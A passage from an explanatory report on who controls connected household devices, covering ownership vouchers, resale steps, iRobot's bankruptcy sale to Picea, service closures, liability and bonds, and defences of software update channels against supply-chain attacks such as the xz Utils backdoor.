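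4. Ana loads the voucher into whatever service she has chosen to manage the robot. The service leaves its address with a rendezvous server, a directory that the robot knows how to contact.
5. Ana switches the robot on. It gets the address from the directory, connects to the service and checks the voucher. The maker's key must match the stored fingerprint, the maker must have signed the distributor's entry, and the distributor must have signed Ana's. The service must also prove that it holds Ana's private key, and the robot proves its own identity in return.
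6. The service gives the robot new credentials for everyday use and for any later sale.

If Ana sells the robot unopened, she signs one more entry to Ben's key, and the robot checks three signatures instead of two. If she has used the robot, step 6 has replaced the maker's fingerprint with that of a key she controls, and her service has a matching new voucher. She signs this voucher to Ben's key and puts the robot back into setup mode. The robot then checks a chain that begins with Ana. The original voucher no longer works, so the distributor can't use it to reclaim the robot.

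The effect of a lost key depends on whose it is and when they lose it. If the distributor loses its key after selling to Ana, nothing happens, because its signature is already in the voucher. If Ana loses hers, the robot still works for her, but she can't sign it over to Ben. While the robot is unopened, the distributor could fix this by signing a new entry directly to Ben. Once Ana has used it, a new signature from the distributor or the maker won't help, and somebody would have to install new credentials in the robot itself.

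Allowing a rescue also lets a dishonest distributor sign the same unopened robot over to two customers, because the robot can't detect whether a second version of the voucher exists. Whichever customer's service reached the robot first would get it.

Ben can still take over the robot if the maker has closed, because the robot checks the signatures without contacting the maker. But the robot needs a working directory to find his service, and the maker may have run the only one it is set up to use. FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Device Onboard PS v2.0 20260402* (2026) allows other arrangements, including a local directory or bypassing directories, but someone has to set these up beforehand. Ben also needs a service that can run this robot, and he may not find one if the robot only ever worked with the maker's cloud.

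Households can't easily use vouchers yet. FDO is mainly for organisations that install many devices. FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Device Onboard* notes that the standard doesn't specify how vouchers should pass through the supply chain, though a working group is now dealing with this. In ordinary second-hand sales, the seller hands over the receipt, and whoever has it can claim to own the device, according to *Secure Ownership Management and Transfer of Consumer Internet of Things Devices* (2024). A voucher would be much harder to forge than a receipt, but it wouldn't erase Ana's maps or sign her phone out of the maker's app, so she would still need to reset the device properly.

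### Designs in which the maker or the last owner must agree

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, took a different approach in BRSKI (Bootstrapping Remote Secure Key Infrastructure). When a new owner connects a device, the owner's network passes a request to a service run by the maker. If the maker agrees, its service signs a short statement, also called a voucher, that instructs the device to trust that network. The maker issues the voucher each time, and the previous owner doesn't sign anything.

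The maker of a BRSKI device can refuse to approve it if it is stolen, and can help a buyer whose seller has disappeared. But the maker could also refuse honest resales to sell more new devices, and it learns about every change of owner. If the maker closes and nobody takes over its service, new owners can't get a voucher. An existing owner can ask in advance for a long-lasting voucher, but it names that owner's network, not a future buyer's.

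Phone activation locks depend on the last owner's consent. A locked iPhone that has been erased still requires the previous owner's Apple account password before anyone can use it, and Android phones have a similar lock. The lock makes a stolen phone worth much less, but it also makes a phone useless to an honest buyer if the seller forgot to remove the lock and no longer answers messages. The buyer can ask the maker for help, but will probably need proof of purchase going back to the original sale.

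Buyers can get locked out of other used devices in the same way, even if nobody designed the feature to stop thieves. In the forum thread *Deregister powerbot from previous owner*, a user named Alexhp11 describes buying a used Samsung robot vacuum on eBay and being unable to add it to an account because Samsung's records still named the previous owner. The app displayed an instruction to send an error report, and Samsung's support staff didn't know how to help.

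| | FDO voucher | BRSKI | Activation lock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must agree to the new owner | The current owner | The maker | The current owner |
| If the seller disappears without releasing the device | The buyer is stuck | The maker can still approve | The buyer must persuade the maker |
| If the maker closes | Resale works if the device can find the buyer's service | No new approvals | A locked device probably stays locked |
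| What stops a thief | Not having the owner's key | The maker's refusal | Not having the owner's password |

Combining these would make sense for household devices. The recorded owner could release a device without asking the maker. If the owner didn't respond, the maker could release it after warning them and waiting a few weeks. An honest buyer would eventually get a working device, and a theft victim would have time to object.

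None of these designs tests whether the new owner is fit to hold the device. FDO checks that Ben has the right key, but not who he is, whether he will install updates or whether he could pay for any harm. The FIDO Alliance warns that an "owner" in its standard may not be the legal owner. BRSKI gives makers a chance to ask such questions but doesn't require them to. The buyer of Essential Plugin would have passed the checks in all three systems, because the seller had agreed to the sale.

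Vetting the buyer hardly matters when someone resells one vacuum, since the maker still controls its software and the buyer can do little harm with it. If a failing company sold 500 delivery robots that share pavements with the public, someone would have to vet the buyer separately, as with a large software project.

### Checks for sellers and buyers

The seller should do most of the work before unplugging the device:

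1. Remove shared users and disconnect outside services, such as a smart-home hub.
2. Remove the device from the account through the app or the maker's website while it is still online.
3. Do a full factory reset, unless removing the device has already triggered one. Then unplug the device and plug it back in. If it rejoins the Wi-Fi network, the reset failed.
4. Check that the device has disappeared from every phone that used it. With a car, do this before handing it over. Which?'s *High numbers of used cars sold could contain previous owners' personal data* (2020) warns that deleting the app doesn't end its access, and that breaking the link requires using the car's own screen.
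5. If the device won't reset, remove it from the account anyway. Rapid7's *Out With the Old, In With the New* (2025) suggests changing the Wi-Fi name, the Wi-Fi password and the account password. If the device held something very sensitive, it is safer to destroy its memory chip than to sell it.

The buyer has the most leverage before paying:

1. Set the device up with a new account while the seller is present. If the maker's records still name the seller, the seller can correct them on the spot.
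2. Ask the seller to open the app and show that the device is gone. Ask a car dealer for written confirmation that it has deleted the data and revoked old access.
3. Reset the device again while it is online, and install any updates before using it.
4. Look for a list of authorised users. If the app doesn't have one, ask the maker who still has access. For a lock or an indoor camera, a buyer who can't get an answer should probably choose a different one.

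## Selling or closing a company that runs other people's devices

Someone who buys a robot maker gets its signing key, and can then change every robot that still takes the company's updates. The households that own the robots don't have to agree to this, and many will never hear of it. The buyer of a second-hand robot, by contrast, gets only that machine, and the maker keeps the key.

### What the buyer of a maker gets

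Suppose the founders of the sixty-person robot company from the inventory sell their shares. The company still holds the signing key, the console accounts and the contract with its hosting company, and the same three engineers can sign updates. But the new owner can replace the directors, who can replace the engineers. The inventory might not change, even though the company would now answer to a different owner.

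The company could instead sell its assets, such as the brand, the source code, the customer database and the signing key. The engineers then have to hand over each control point separately, and may forget one. They may also keep a copy of the key, deliberately or not.

The robots can't detect either kind of sale, because they check an update's signature and not who owns the company behind it. An asset sale is usually riskier for households, because a buyer will pay for the control points but would rather leave behind the duties to repair robots and compensate people.

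### iRobot's sale to its supplier

iRobot introduced the Roomba vacuum in 2002 and has sold more than 50 million devices, according to Demaitre (2026), in *iRobot emerges from Chapter 11 as restructured Picea U.S. subsidiary*. Amazon agreed to buy the company in 2022, but the two abandoned the deal in January 2024 after European regulators signalled their opposition. Cheaper Chinese vacuums were taking iRobot's customers. Picea, a company based in Shenzhen, built most Roombas in Vietnam, and American tariffs on Vietnamese goods cost iRobot $23 million in 2025, as Liebergall (2025), in *Roomba bites the dust*, reported.

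Picea gained control of iRobot by becoming its main creditor. ElevenFlo's *iRobot Corporation* reports that a Hong Kong affiliate of Picea bought iRobot's main loan in November 2025, when iRobot owed about $191 million on it. iRobot also owed Picea about $161.5 million for robots, $90.9 million of it overdue. The only other serious buyer had withdrawn in October.

iRobot filed for bankruptcy on 14 December 2025 with a plan that Picea had already accepted. According to the US Bankruptcy Court for the District of Delaware's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Order* (2026), voting closed at 11:59 that night. Only holders of the loan and the supply debt could vote, and Picea's affiliate held all of both. It received 95% of the new shares in exchange for the loan and 5% in exchange for $74 million of the supply debt. iRobot still owes Picea about $84 million more, so Picea is now its owner,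 its main manufacturer and a large creditor.

The old shareholders got nothing, and iRobot promised to pay its other suppliers in full. Knauth reports in *Judge clears bankrupt IRobot’s sale to Chinese manufacturer* that the judge approved the plan on 22 January 2026, noting its "overwhelming support" from creditors. The deal took effect the next day. Owning a Roomba did not entitle anyone to vote on the plan, even though iRobot might hold a map of the owner's home.

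Contracts often include a change-of-control clause, a safeguard that lets one party leave if the other gets a new owner. A hosting company or software supplier might have used one to object to Picea, but the judge also ordered that the deal would not count as a change of control under iRobot's contracts and that suppliers could not use such clauses to end them. This helped keep the app running, but it also shows that a bankruptcy court may override a change-of-control clause that a company relies on.

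By the four tests, Picea is arguably a more responsible holder than iRobot was. It has more than 7,000 employees, has made over 20 million robot vacuums and hopes to sell more. iRobot had less than $25 million in cash in autumn 2025, according to AppleInsider. That is under 50 cents for each device it had ever sold.

The main objection to Picea is that it answers to the Chinese government. US Congress members Ritchie Torres and Zach Nunn (2026) wrote to the Treasury Secretary on 8 January to ask for a national security review. They argued that China requires companies by law to share data with its intelligence services on request, and that Roombas collect floor plans from tens of millions of American homes. They also noted that Picea had belonged to a Chinese government support programme. They offered no evidence that Picea had misused a robot or its data.

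### What iRobot Safe covers

To answer such concerns, iRobot (2026) set up a separate American subsidiary, iRobot Safe, responsible for protecting US consumer data. Its board is made up of US citizens, and it has its own chief executive and an independent data security officer. According to ElevenFlo's summary of the court filings, iRobot must keep Americans' data in the United States and restrict foreign access to it. The security officer can't have ties to Picea. One of the parent company's five directors also sits on the subsidiary's board.

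iRobot's announcement refers once to protecting "connected devices", but the measures it describes are about data:

| Control point | What iRobot has announced |
|---|---|
| Stored data about Americans | iRobot Safe protects it |
| Stored data about customers elsewhere | "Other iRobot controls", with no details |
| Update channel and signing key | Nothing specific |
| Servers that send commands to robots | Nothing specific |
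| Software installed at the factory | Nothing specific; Picea builds the robots |

The gap around updates matters because whoever writes a robot's software decides what it records and where it sends the recordings. Even if iRobot Safe protected every map in its database, an update could make the vacuums send new maps somewhere else. iRobot's engineering stays in Massachusetts, so the people who sign updates may be the same as before, but they now work for a company that Picea owns outright. Nothing iRobot has announced would let iRobot Safe block a release. Private agreements might fill this gap, but customers can't rely on terms they have never seen.

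iRobot could close the gap by giving iRobot Safe the signing key. Picea's engineers could still write software, but an update would reach American homes only after the independent board's staff had checked and signed it. TikTok offered the US government something similar for its app, with the software company Oracle inspecting the source code. The government rejected the offer, partly because it doubted that anyone could review so much code. A vacuum has far less code than TikTok, so the check would be more realistic, though it would delay urgent fixes and require skilled staff.

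It is also unclear who would enforce the promises about data. The court closed the bankruptcy case on 25 February 2026, according to Stretto, the claims administrator. The judge kept the power to decide later disputes about the plan, but someone would have to notice a breach and bring it to him. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that break their public privacy promises, but it has less basis to act over updates because iRobot has promised so little about them.

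### A security review with no public result

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) examines foreign purchases of American businesses for national security risks. On 20 January the US government told the bankruptcy court that CFIUS might review the iRobot deal (Bloomberg Government, *Roomba Maker Bankruptcy Deal May Pose Security Risk, US Says*, 2026). In its filing, the government warned that a review could affect the deal's timing and terms, but did not identify a specific danger.

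Knauth reported after the hearing that the sale still needed clearance from other regulators. But the plan required foreign-investment approval only "to the extent required", and iRobot could waive that condition with Picea's consent, without going back to the judge. The deal closed the next day. Torres and Nunn had asked for a briefing by 8 February, but neither CFIUS nor the companies appear to have announced the outcome of any review. The law keeps CFIUS proceedings confidential, so CFIUS may have approved the deal, imposed private conditions or never opened a case, or it may still be reviewing the deal.

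CFIUS can also act after a deal has closed. The Chinese company Kunlun took control of the dating app Grindr in 2016 without asking for a review, and in 2019 CFIUS made it agree to sell. But a late order can't recover data or signing keys that someone has already copied.

The government did act on robots more generally on 28 July 2026, when the telecommunications regulator, the FCC, stopped authorising most new foreign-made robots for sale in the United States. The Department of War or the Department of Homeland Security can grant exceptions. The ban covers future Roombas (Mangalam, 2026, *The US foreign-made robot crackdown is coming for future Roombas too*). Shops can keep selling models that the FCC had already authorised, and the ban does not affect robots people already own.

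The ban brought robots under an earlier FCC rule that barred makers of banned types of equipment from modifying models the regulator had already approved. Taken literally, the rule would have stopped them from sending security fixes to robots already in people's homes, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *FCC adds foreign produced power inverters and advanced robotic devices*. The FCC waived the rule the same day, so approved robots can receive updates that protect consumers until at least 1 January 2029. It had little choice, since a robot without fixes is easier for a stranger to take over. But the waiver also keeps open the update channel, which a hostile owner of the company could use to do harm.

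Even a thorough foreign-investment review would miss many bad buyers. CFIUS asks whether a foreign buyer threatens national security, not whether the buyer can maintain the devices or pay for an accident. It would not review an American buyer, even one with no engineers and no money.

### Closure and rescue

Some makers close before anyone buys them. In April 2022 the servers behind Insteon, a brand of smart switches and dimmers, stopped without warning. CNX Software's *Is your Smart Home product being shutdown?* reports that a small group of Insteon users then bought what was left of the company. They first brought the hubs back online, before they had gained access to Insteon's website, email service or social media accounts. They then introduced a $39.95 annual subscription for customers who use the hub.

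Insteon's users were lucky that the buyers depended on the products themselves and soon published the name of the new chief executive, Ken Fairbanks. But for a while, the users' hubs were taking instructions from people they couldn't identify. The buyer of Essential Plugin could have bought Insteon and got the hubs working again in the same way, and customers would probably have been just as relieved.

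Owners who commented on CNX Software's article said their wall switches had never stopped working, because only the optional hub needed Insteon's servers. Moxie, a companion robot for children, depended on servers much more, because it used language models in the cloud to hold conversations. When its maker, Embodied, ran out of money in late 2024, parents faced having to tell their children that the robot would soon stop talking. Former staff helped develop OpenMoxie, free software that lets a home computer replace the company's servers. But robots first needed an update from Embodied, which the company had to send while the old servers were still running.

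OpenMoxie gave control to the families, an unusually good result, but only for families with someone who can run a server. The vacuum maker Neato took a simpler approach. AppleInsider reports that after Neato shut down in 2023, its parent company Vorwerk kept the servers running until October 2025. This gave customers more than two years to replace their vacuums, but it depended on a parent company that was solvent and willing to pay.

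A Roomba would still clean without its app or servers, as Liebergall noted before the sale. This design lets judges and regulators refuse an unsuitable buyer without disabling millions of machines. If a device is useless without its maker's cloud, almost any buyer will seem better to them than closure.

### Why a buyer with few assets can bid more

A failing company tends to accept the highest bid, and the highest bidder may be the one with the least to lose. The economist Steven Shavell showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that liability gives people too little reason to take care when they can't pay for all the harm they might cause.

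Suppose a company controls devices that could cause one accident, which would do $10 million of harm. The chance of an accident is 10%, and the company can cut it to 4% by spending $0.2 million on precautions such as better security. Two buyers expect the same profits from the business, but one has ample assets and the other has only $1 million that a court could take.

| | Buyer with ample assets | Buyer with $1 million |
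|---|---|---|
| Expected cost without care | 10% × $10m = $1.0m | 10% × $1m = $0.1m |
| Expected cost with care | $0.2m + 4% × $10m = $0.6m | $0.2m + 4% × $1m = $0.24m |
| Cheapest choice | Take care, at $0.6m | Take no care, at $0.1m |
| Expected harm that nobody compensates | None | $0.9m |

The poorer buyer expects to pay $0.5 million less, so it can bid $0.5 million more for the same business. Victims lose $0.9 million on average, while the buyer and seller together gain $0.5 million, so society is $0.4 million worse off. In a competitive auction, most of the $0.5 million would go to the seller, or to its creditors if it is bankrupt. The seller and creditors therefore have a financial reason not to ask many questions about the buyer.

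Care becomes worthwhile once a buyer has more than about $3.3 million at risk, because the six-point drop in probability is then worth more than $0.2 million. A buyer with $4 million would take care even though it could not pay for the whole accident, and it could still outbid the richest buyer by $0.24 million.

The example depends on several assumptions:

- The company must pay for any accident whether or not it was careless, and victims can always find it and prove their case.
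- Both buyers know the probabilities and care only about their average costs.
- The $1 million includes everything a court could take after an accident, including the business itself.
- Neither buyer has insurance, fears prison or would lose future customers.

The most important omission may be the loss of future customers. If an accident also cost the poorer buyer $3 million in later sales, the buyer would have $4 million at risk and would take care. This favours a buyer like Picea, which wants to sell vacuums for years, over one that only wants to extract money from the devices already sold. Victims may also fail to find the company or prove their case, which would make even the rich buyer less careful.

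A large company can buy the business through a subsidiary with almost no assets, and courts seldom make a parent company pay its subsidiary's debts. Anyone assessing a buyer should therefore look at the accounts of the particular company that will hold the signing key.

### What happened when Texas required bonds

Small oil and gas producers can leave wells unplugged, or contaminate groundwater, and then go bankrupt. From late 2001, Texas made producers post a bond before they could renew their annual licences. A bond is a promise by an insurer or bank to pay up to a fixed amount if a company fails to meet its obligations. The economist Judson Boomhower studied the rule's effects in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019). Because the licences expired in different months, Boomhower could compare firms already under the rule with those not yet under it.

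About 6% of producers left the market almost immediately. Most were small, and they were more likely than others to have poor environmental records. The small producers that stayed cut their output somewhat and did less environmental damage. Larger firms with better records took over most of the departing firms' production, and operations ended at some wells that had cost society more than they were worth.

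Most Texas producers could meet the rule with fairly small bonds, starting at $25,000 for up to ten wells. The effect probably came partly from the bond sellers, who risked their own money and so had a reason to charge unreliable firms more or turn them away. In Shavell's terms, a bond makes a firm care about losses larger than its own assets, as long as the bond's price depends on how careful the firm is.

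The study is good evidence that bonds can change who owns a dangerous business and how they run it. But an insurer can inspect a well and estimate the cost of plugging it, whereas nobody knows what a takeover of 40,000 robots would cost. An insurer might therefore charge a great deal for a bond or refuse to issue one.

Bonds would be easier to use for the predictable costs of closing. Suppose it costs $300,000 a year to run the robots' servers and employ someone to fix urgent flaws. A bond covering two years would need to be $600,000, or $15 per robot. If the maker closed, a regulator could claim the bond and pay another company to do the work. But even a careful start-up might struggle to get a bond, which would leave more devices controlled by a few large firms. Neither US nor EU law appears to require such bonds from makers of connected devices in general.

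### Liabilities left behind

Successor liability is the rule that the buyer of a business sometimes takes on its debts and the legal claims against it. In a share sale, the company that was sold continues to exist and remains responsible for them. iRobot, for example, still answers for its robots after its purchase by Picea, except for claims that the bankruptcy discharged.

In most of the United States, someone who buys only a company's assets does not inherit its liabilities. Courts make exceptions if the buyer agreed to take them on, if the deal was really a merger, if the new business merely continues the old one or if the parties intended to cheat creditors. A few states, including California, can also hold a buyer responsible for defects in products made before the sale if it keeps making the same product line. A careful lawyer can often structure the sale to avoid all of these exceptions.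 The old company then keeps the liabilities, uses the sale proceeds to pay its creditors and dissolves, leaving an injured household with nobody to sue.

Bankruptcy courts can let a company sell assets "free and clear" of earlier claims. This attracts buyers who would worry about unknown debts, but the protection has limits. In 2009, General Motors sold most of its business to a new company this way. The old company had known about a faulty ignition switch but had not told drivers. An appeals court ruled in 2016 that the bankruptcy order could not block many of their claims against the new company, because the drivers had not received proper notice of the sale.

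The ruling should encourage sellers to disclose the security flaws they know about, but it doesn't help with flaws that nobody has found yet. The buyer would usually be responsible for harm from its own updates, so it might decide to send none. A seller can prevent this with a contract that requires the buyer to support existing devices for a fixed number of years. The contract should also let customers enforce that promise, since the seller may no longer exist.

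### The ombudsman in the 23andMe case

American bankruptcy law gives personal data some separate protection. If a bankrupt company wants to sell customers' data in a way that conflicts with its privacy policy, the court must appoint a consumer privacy ombudsman as its adviser. The genetic testing company 23andMe went bankrupt in March 2025 with the data of about 15 million customers. The court appointed Neil Richards, a law professor, who recommended asking customers for consent before the sale. More than two dozen states also objected to a sale without consent.

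In June the judge approved a $305 million sale to a non-profit led by 23andMe's co-founder, Anne Wojcicki. The buyer promised to honour the existing privacy policy, set up a privacy advisory board and let customers delete their data. It did not have to get every customer's consent before the sale. About 1.9 million people had asked 23andMe to delete their data since the bankruptcy filing.

The ombudsman gave customers someone to speak for them in court, which Roomba owners lacked. But an ombudsman can only advise, and the law covers the sale of data, not control of devices. It probably did not apply to iRobot, because the data stayed with the same company under a new owner. Congress could extend the role to any bankruptcy that transfers control of devices in people's homes. The ombudsman could then ask who will hold the signing key and how long the buyer will provide updates.

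### Escrow and notice of closure

In a software escrow, a maker deposits its source code with an independent company, which releases it to named customers if the maker closes or stops providing support. Businesses often ask for this when they buy important software. US bankruptcy law gives some protection to customers who hold a licence and an escrow agreement, so a bankrupt maker can't simply cancel the arrangement.

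Source code alone would not have kept Moxie or the 40,000 household robots working. The robots accept only signed updates, so whoever took over would also need the signing key, build instructions, server configuration and domain name. Makers also tend to let the code they deposit in escrow go out of date. Putting the signing key in escrow would make it available to a successor, but it would also give another company the means to change every robot. Someone competent must also be willing to take over, because a household can't maintain a million lines of code itself.

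The maker can reduce this dependence by preparing a final update that lets the robots work with a home server or a different provider instead of the maker's servers. The escrow company would hold the update, already signed, and release it only if the maker closes, so it would never need the signing key. The maker would have to retest the update after each important change to its software, and anyone who stole it could release it early.

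From 11 December 2027, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires a maker that is closing, and so will be unable to meet its duties under the Act, to tell the authorities before it closes. It must also tell users, by any means available and as far as possible. Importers and distributors that learn of a closure must pass on the news, which helps when a maker closes without telling anyone.

The Act sets no minimum period for this notice, so a maker could presumably notify its customers on a Friday and shut its servers the following Monday. It doesn't have to hand over its keys or pay for anyone to continue the service, and a fine has little effect on a company with no money left. The duty also doesn't cover sales where the business continues, so European Roomba owners would not have received a notice about Picea.

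Even a week's warning lets people download their data, install a last update and disconnect anything they no longer trust. Makers should collect working email addresses and write the notice while they can still pay their bills. If a hosting company cuts off a bankrupt maker before the notice goes out, the maker can't warn people through its own app.

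## Protecting the update channel against takeover

A maker can lose control of its update channel to an attacker, as well as through a sale or closure. Someone who steals a signing key, or breaks into the server that builds the software, can send code to every device while the maker carries on as usual. Engineers have developed many safeguards against this, and most check who is sending an update.

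### How an update reaches a robot

An update for the household robot goes through five steps, which depend on different people and machines.

| Step | What happens | Who or what has to be trustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | An engineer changes the source code | Everyone who can change the code, and whoever reviews it |
| Building | A server turns the source code into a program | The server, its settings and the outside components it fetches |
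| Signing | A person or a machine marks the program with the signing key | Everyone who can use the key |
| Distribution | The maker's servers offer the program to robots | Whoever controls the servers and the domain name |
| Acceptance | The robot checks the signature and installs the program | The robot's checking software, and the factory that stored the maker's public key in it |

The robot checks only the update's signature, so it will accept malicious code that was added while engineers were writing or building the program, because that code is signed with the rest.

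An attacker can sign malicious software without copying the signing key. In August 2008, an intruder got into a system at the Linux company Red Hat and signed several malicious versions of a remote login program. Samuel, Mathewson and colleagues (2010) report in *Survivable Key Compromise in Software Update Systems* that Red Hat believed the key had stayed safe inside special hardware. They treat the ability to get any file signed as equivalent to having the key. The inventory entry for a signing key should therefore also name everyone who can use the signing machine.

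On npm, the JavaScript package directory, authors don't sign their packages. npm accepts a release from anyone logged in to a maintainer's account, or from a build service that a maintainer has authorised. InfoQ's *GitHub Hardens npm and Actions Defaults, Drawing Debate over Delays versus Signing* (2026) reports programmers' complaints that npm had refused for a decade to let authors sign. One reply was that a compromised build system would sign the malicious version too.

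### Stolen maintainer accounts

When someone steals a maintainer's account, the maintainer usually still has access to it and doesn't know that someone else also controls the package. Most of the large npm attacks of 2026 used worms, which are programs that spread by themselves. When a developer installs an infected package, the worm searches the developer's computer for passwords and access tokens. It then uses them to publish infected versions of the developer's own packages, which infect more developers.

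The ChainDrop worm started on 4 August 2026 with the GitHub account of one maintainer of keyv, a popular library for storing data. By the next day it had infected more than 430 packages with a combined two billion monthly installs, according to *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (Muncaster, 2026). That figure measures how often those packages are normally installed, and the number of infected computers is unknown, but the attack still shows how much can depend on one person's account.

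On 1 June, an attacker published malicious versions of 32 Red Hat packages within 72 seconds. Researchers disagreed about whose authority the attacker had used. *Attackers Hijack Red Hat npm Scope to Steal Cloud Secrets* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Aikido concluded the attacker had compromised the build system rather than a personal account. BoostSecurity's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* (2026) traced the activity to a legitimate maintainer's account, but this early analysis could not confirm how the attacker got in. The two findings are consistent if the attacker used the maintainer's account to give the build service new instructions, and the service then published the packages with its own credentials.

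Victims have little hope of compensation, whoever the thieves are. Some of the thieves probably work for governments. Ofonagoro (2026), in *Amazon Links Four npm Supply-Chain Attacks to North Korea’s Sapphire Sleet*, reports that Amazon attributes four of the attacks to a North Korean hacking group. Others appear to be ordinary criminals. In late August, Australian police arrested the people behind TeamPCP, a group connected with this family of worms, but another attack with the same tools followed about a day later. Benamou (2026), in *Shai-Hulud Trinitite Hits @7nohe/openapi-react-query-codegen*, could not tell whether that attack came from the group's leftover access or from someone else.

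### Compromised build systems

An intruder who controls a project's build system can publish malicious updates without anyone's password. On 11 May 2026, attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a widely used set of tools for building web applications, in six minutes and without stealing any npm passwords or tokens from the maintainers. InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) explains that an outsider had proposed a change to the project, as anyone can in open-source software. Unsafe settings let the outsider's code run inside the project's build service, where it later took over a release that the maintainers had started for unrelated reasons.

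Outside researchers spotted the malicious packages within about 20 minutes. TanStack's own monitoring missed them, and the project admitted that they might have gone unnoticed for much longer if the worm inside them hadn't accidentally broken TanStack's tests. The worm still spread to more than 170 packages, including some from the AI company Mistral, according to SLSA (2026), a project that grades how well build systems resist tampering.

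Companies that sell software directly have the same problem. In June 2026, Wordfence's *PSA* (2026) reported that ShapedPlugin, which sells WordPress plugins, had been sending its paying customers a backdoor through its official update system. The free versions on WordPress.org were clean. Wordfence suspects that an intruder got into the build system, because only four files in the plugin it examined had changed on the day the backdoor appeared, all within two hours. ShapedPlugin has not confirmed this.

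ShapedPlugin's customers had followed security experts' advice to buy from the real vendor and install updates promptly. They were still better off than Essential Plugin's users, whose attacker was the plugins' new owner. ShapedPlugin was itself a victim, and it answered Wordfence's questions and promised clean versions. But Wordfence could still download a backdoored plugin from the company on 12 June, eight days after someone publicly disclosed a related backdoor in another of its products.

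### Patient infiltration at xz Utils

A maintainer can also willingly give authority to an attacker. xz Utils is a set of free compression tools that most Linux systems include. In late 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan began sending useful improvements to its unpaid maintainer, Lasse Collin. In 2022, other accounts with almost no history complained that Collin was too slow and pressed him to accept help. Collin gradually gave Jia Tan more authority, including the right to publish releases.

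In February 2024, Jia Tan, whom nobody has publicly identified, published a version with a hidden backdoor. On many Linux systems, it would have let anyone with a particular secret key run commands through the remote login service. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that logins on a test machine were taking about half a second too long, and published his findings on 29 March. By then the backdoor had reached test versions of Debian, Fedora and other Linux distributions, but not the stable versions that most servers use.

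The stranger who took over event-stream got control after a single offer of help, whereas Jia Tan spent more than two years earning it. Jia Tan was competent, and Collin had good reason to be grateful for the help. Stronger passwords would not have stopped Jia Tan, who was using a legitimate account, but asking for a legal name might have helped.

Part of the backdoor was in the release files that Jia Tan uploaded but not in the project's public source code. Few people compared the two, partly because release files often contain automatically generated material that the source code lacks.

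### The Update Framework

The Update Framework (TUF) is a design for update systems that stay safe when someone steals some of their keys. It grew out of the updater for Tor, a network for anonymous browsing. TUF gives different jobs to different keys. The Update Framework's *Roles and metadata* describes four required roles, each of which signs its own file:

- **Root** lists the keys that belong to every role and the number of them that must sign.
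- **Targets** lists the updates themselves, with the size and fingerprint of each file.
- **Snapshot** lists the current version of every targets file, so that an attacker can't combine old and new ones.
- **Timestamp** identifies the latest snapshot. A server signs it again at short intervals, and it expires quickly.

A robot that uses TUF first downloads the timestamp file. If that file points to a new snapshot, the robot downloads the snapshot file, then the targets file and finally the update. It checks the signatures and expiry date on each of the first three files and compares the update with the fingerprint in the targets file.

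A thief with only the timestamp key can't install anything, but can stop robots from finding new updates until one of the other lists expires. To install malicious software, the thief needs enough keys for each of the targets, snapshot and timestamp roles, or for root alone. Makers often keep the timestamp and snapshot keys on servers that sign automatically, so the targets keys may be the only serious obstacle apart from root.

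Holders of the root keys can also replace a stolen key by signing a new list without it. Devices stop accepting the stolen key once they receive the list. The Linux distribution Fedora had no such method in 2008, when an intruder reached the server that held its signing key. According to Samuel and colleagues, Fedora sent out a new key in a package signed with the old one, which the intruder might have had. Sigstore's *Why does it need to be so TUF?* recommends splitting root authority among several keys, keeping them far apart and bringing them together only to approve new keys. If a thief gets enough root keys, the maker needs some other trusted way to reach its devices, which for a robot might mean a recall.

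The targets role can delegate part of its authority. In a prototype for Python's software directory, each of more than 8,000 libraries had its own role, so a thief with one developer's keys could not have altered anyone else's library. In the same way, the robot's maker could let the speech module's two-person supplier sign speech updates and nothing else. Uptane is a standard that applies TUF's separation of roles to cars, whose software comes from many suppliers.

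Expiry dates also help when a maker abandons its products, because a device can detect that the lists have expired and nobody is renewing them. The designers let each product respond differently, so the robot might warn the household or only record an error that nobody reads.

Samuel and colleagues assume that the project's internal processes are secure, so TUF would not have stopped Jia Tan or the attackers who took over TanStack's releases before the packages reached npm.

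### Three signatures out of five

A role can have several keys and require more than one signature, which engineers call a threshold signature. Suppose that the targets role has five keys and needs three of them. Suppose also that each key has a 5% chance of theft over some period, and that the thefts are independent. A thief can take over the role with three, four or five stolen keys:

- Exactly three: 10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² ≈ 0.1128%
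- Exactly four: 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 ≈ 0.0030%
- All five: 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.00003%

The 10 is the number of ways to choose three keys out of five, and the 5 is the number of ways to choose four. The total probability is about 0.12%, or one in 860. With a single key it would be 5%, which is 43 times higher.

Requiring all five signatures would make theft even less likely, but losing one key would then lock the maker out of its own update channel. The next table assumes that each key also has an independent 5% chance of becoming unusable, for example in a fire.

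| Signatures required | Chance that a thief can sign | Chance that the maker can't |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 of 2 | 0.25% | 9.75% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 22.6% |

The robot's maker currently has one key that any of three engineers can use. If each engineer's account has a 5% chance of theft, the chance that a thief can use the key is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. Giving the engineers separate keys and requiring two of the three for each update would reduce the chance of a takeover to about 0.7%.

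These figures are invented, and Samuel and colleagues warn that nobody can measure such probabilities well. The assumption of independence matters more than the figures. If one company holds all five keys, a single event can affect all of them. An intruder may get into the network where the company stores them, a court may order the company to sign something, or the owners may sell the company.

Suppose there is a 2% chance of any such event. The total risk is then 2% + 98% × 0.12%, or about 2.1%, 18 times the earlier figure. Adding more keys can't bring it below 2%, since the same event would affect the new ones too. This can happen even if the company holds only three of the five keys, because three are enough to sign.

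Small organisations find it hard to keep keys apart. Samuel and colleagues recommend separate computers and different passwords, and point out that keys stored together are only as secure as a single key. They also suggest creating the keys with different software, in case one program has a flaw. Separate computers help protect keys from theft, but they do not keep them from someone who buys the company. Picea bought all of iRobot, so it would have got every key, however many there were.

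### Provenance records and trusted publishing

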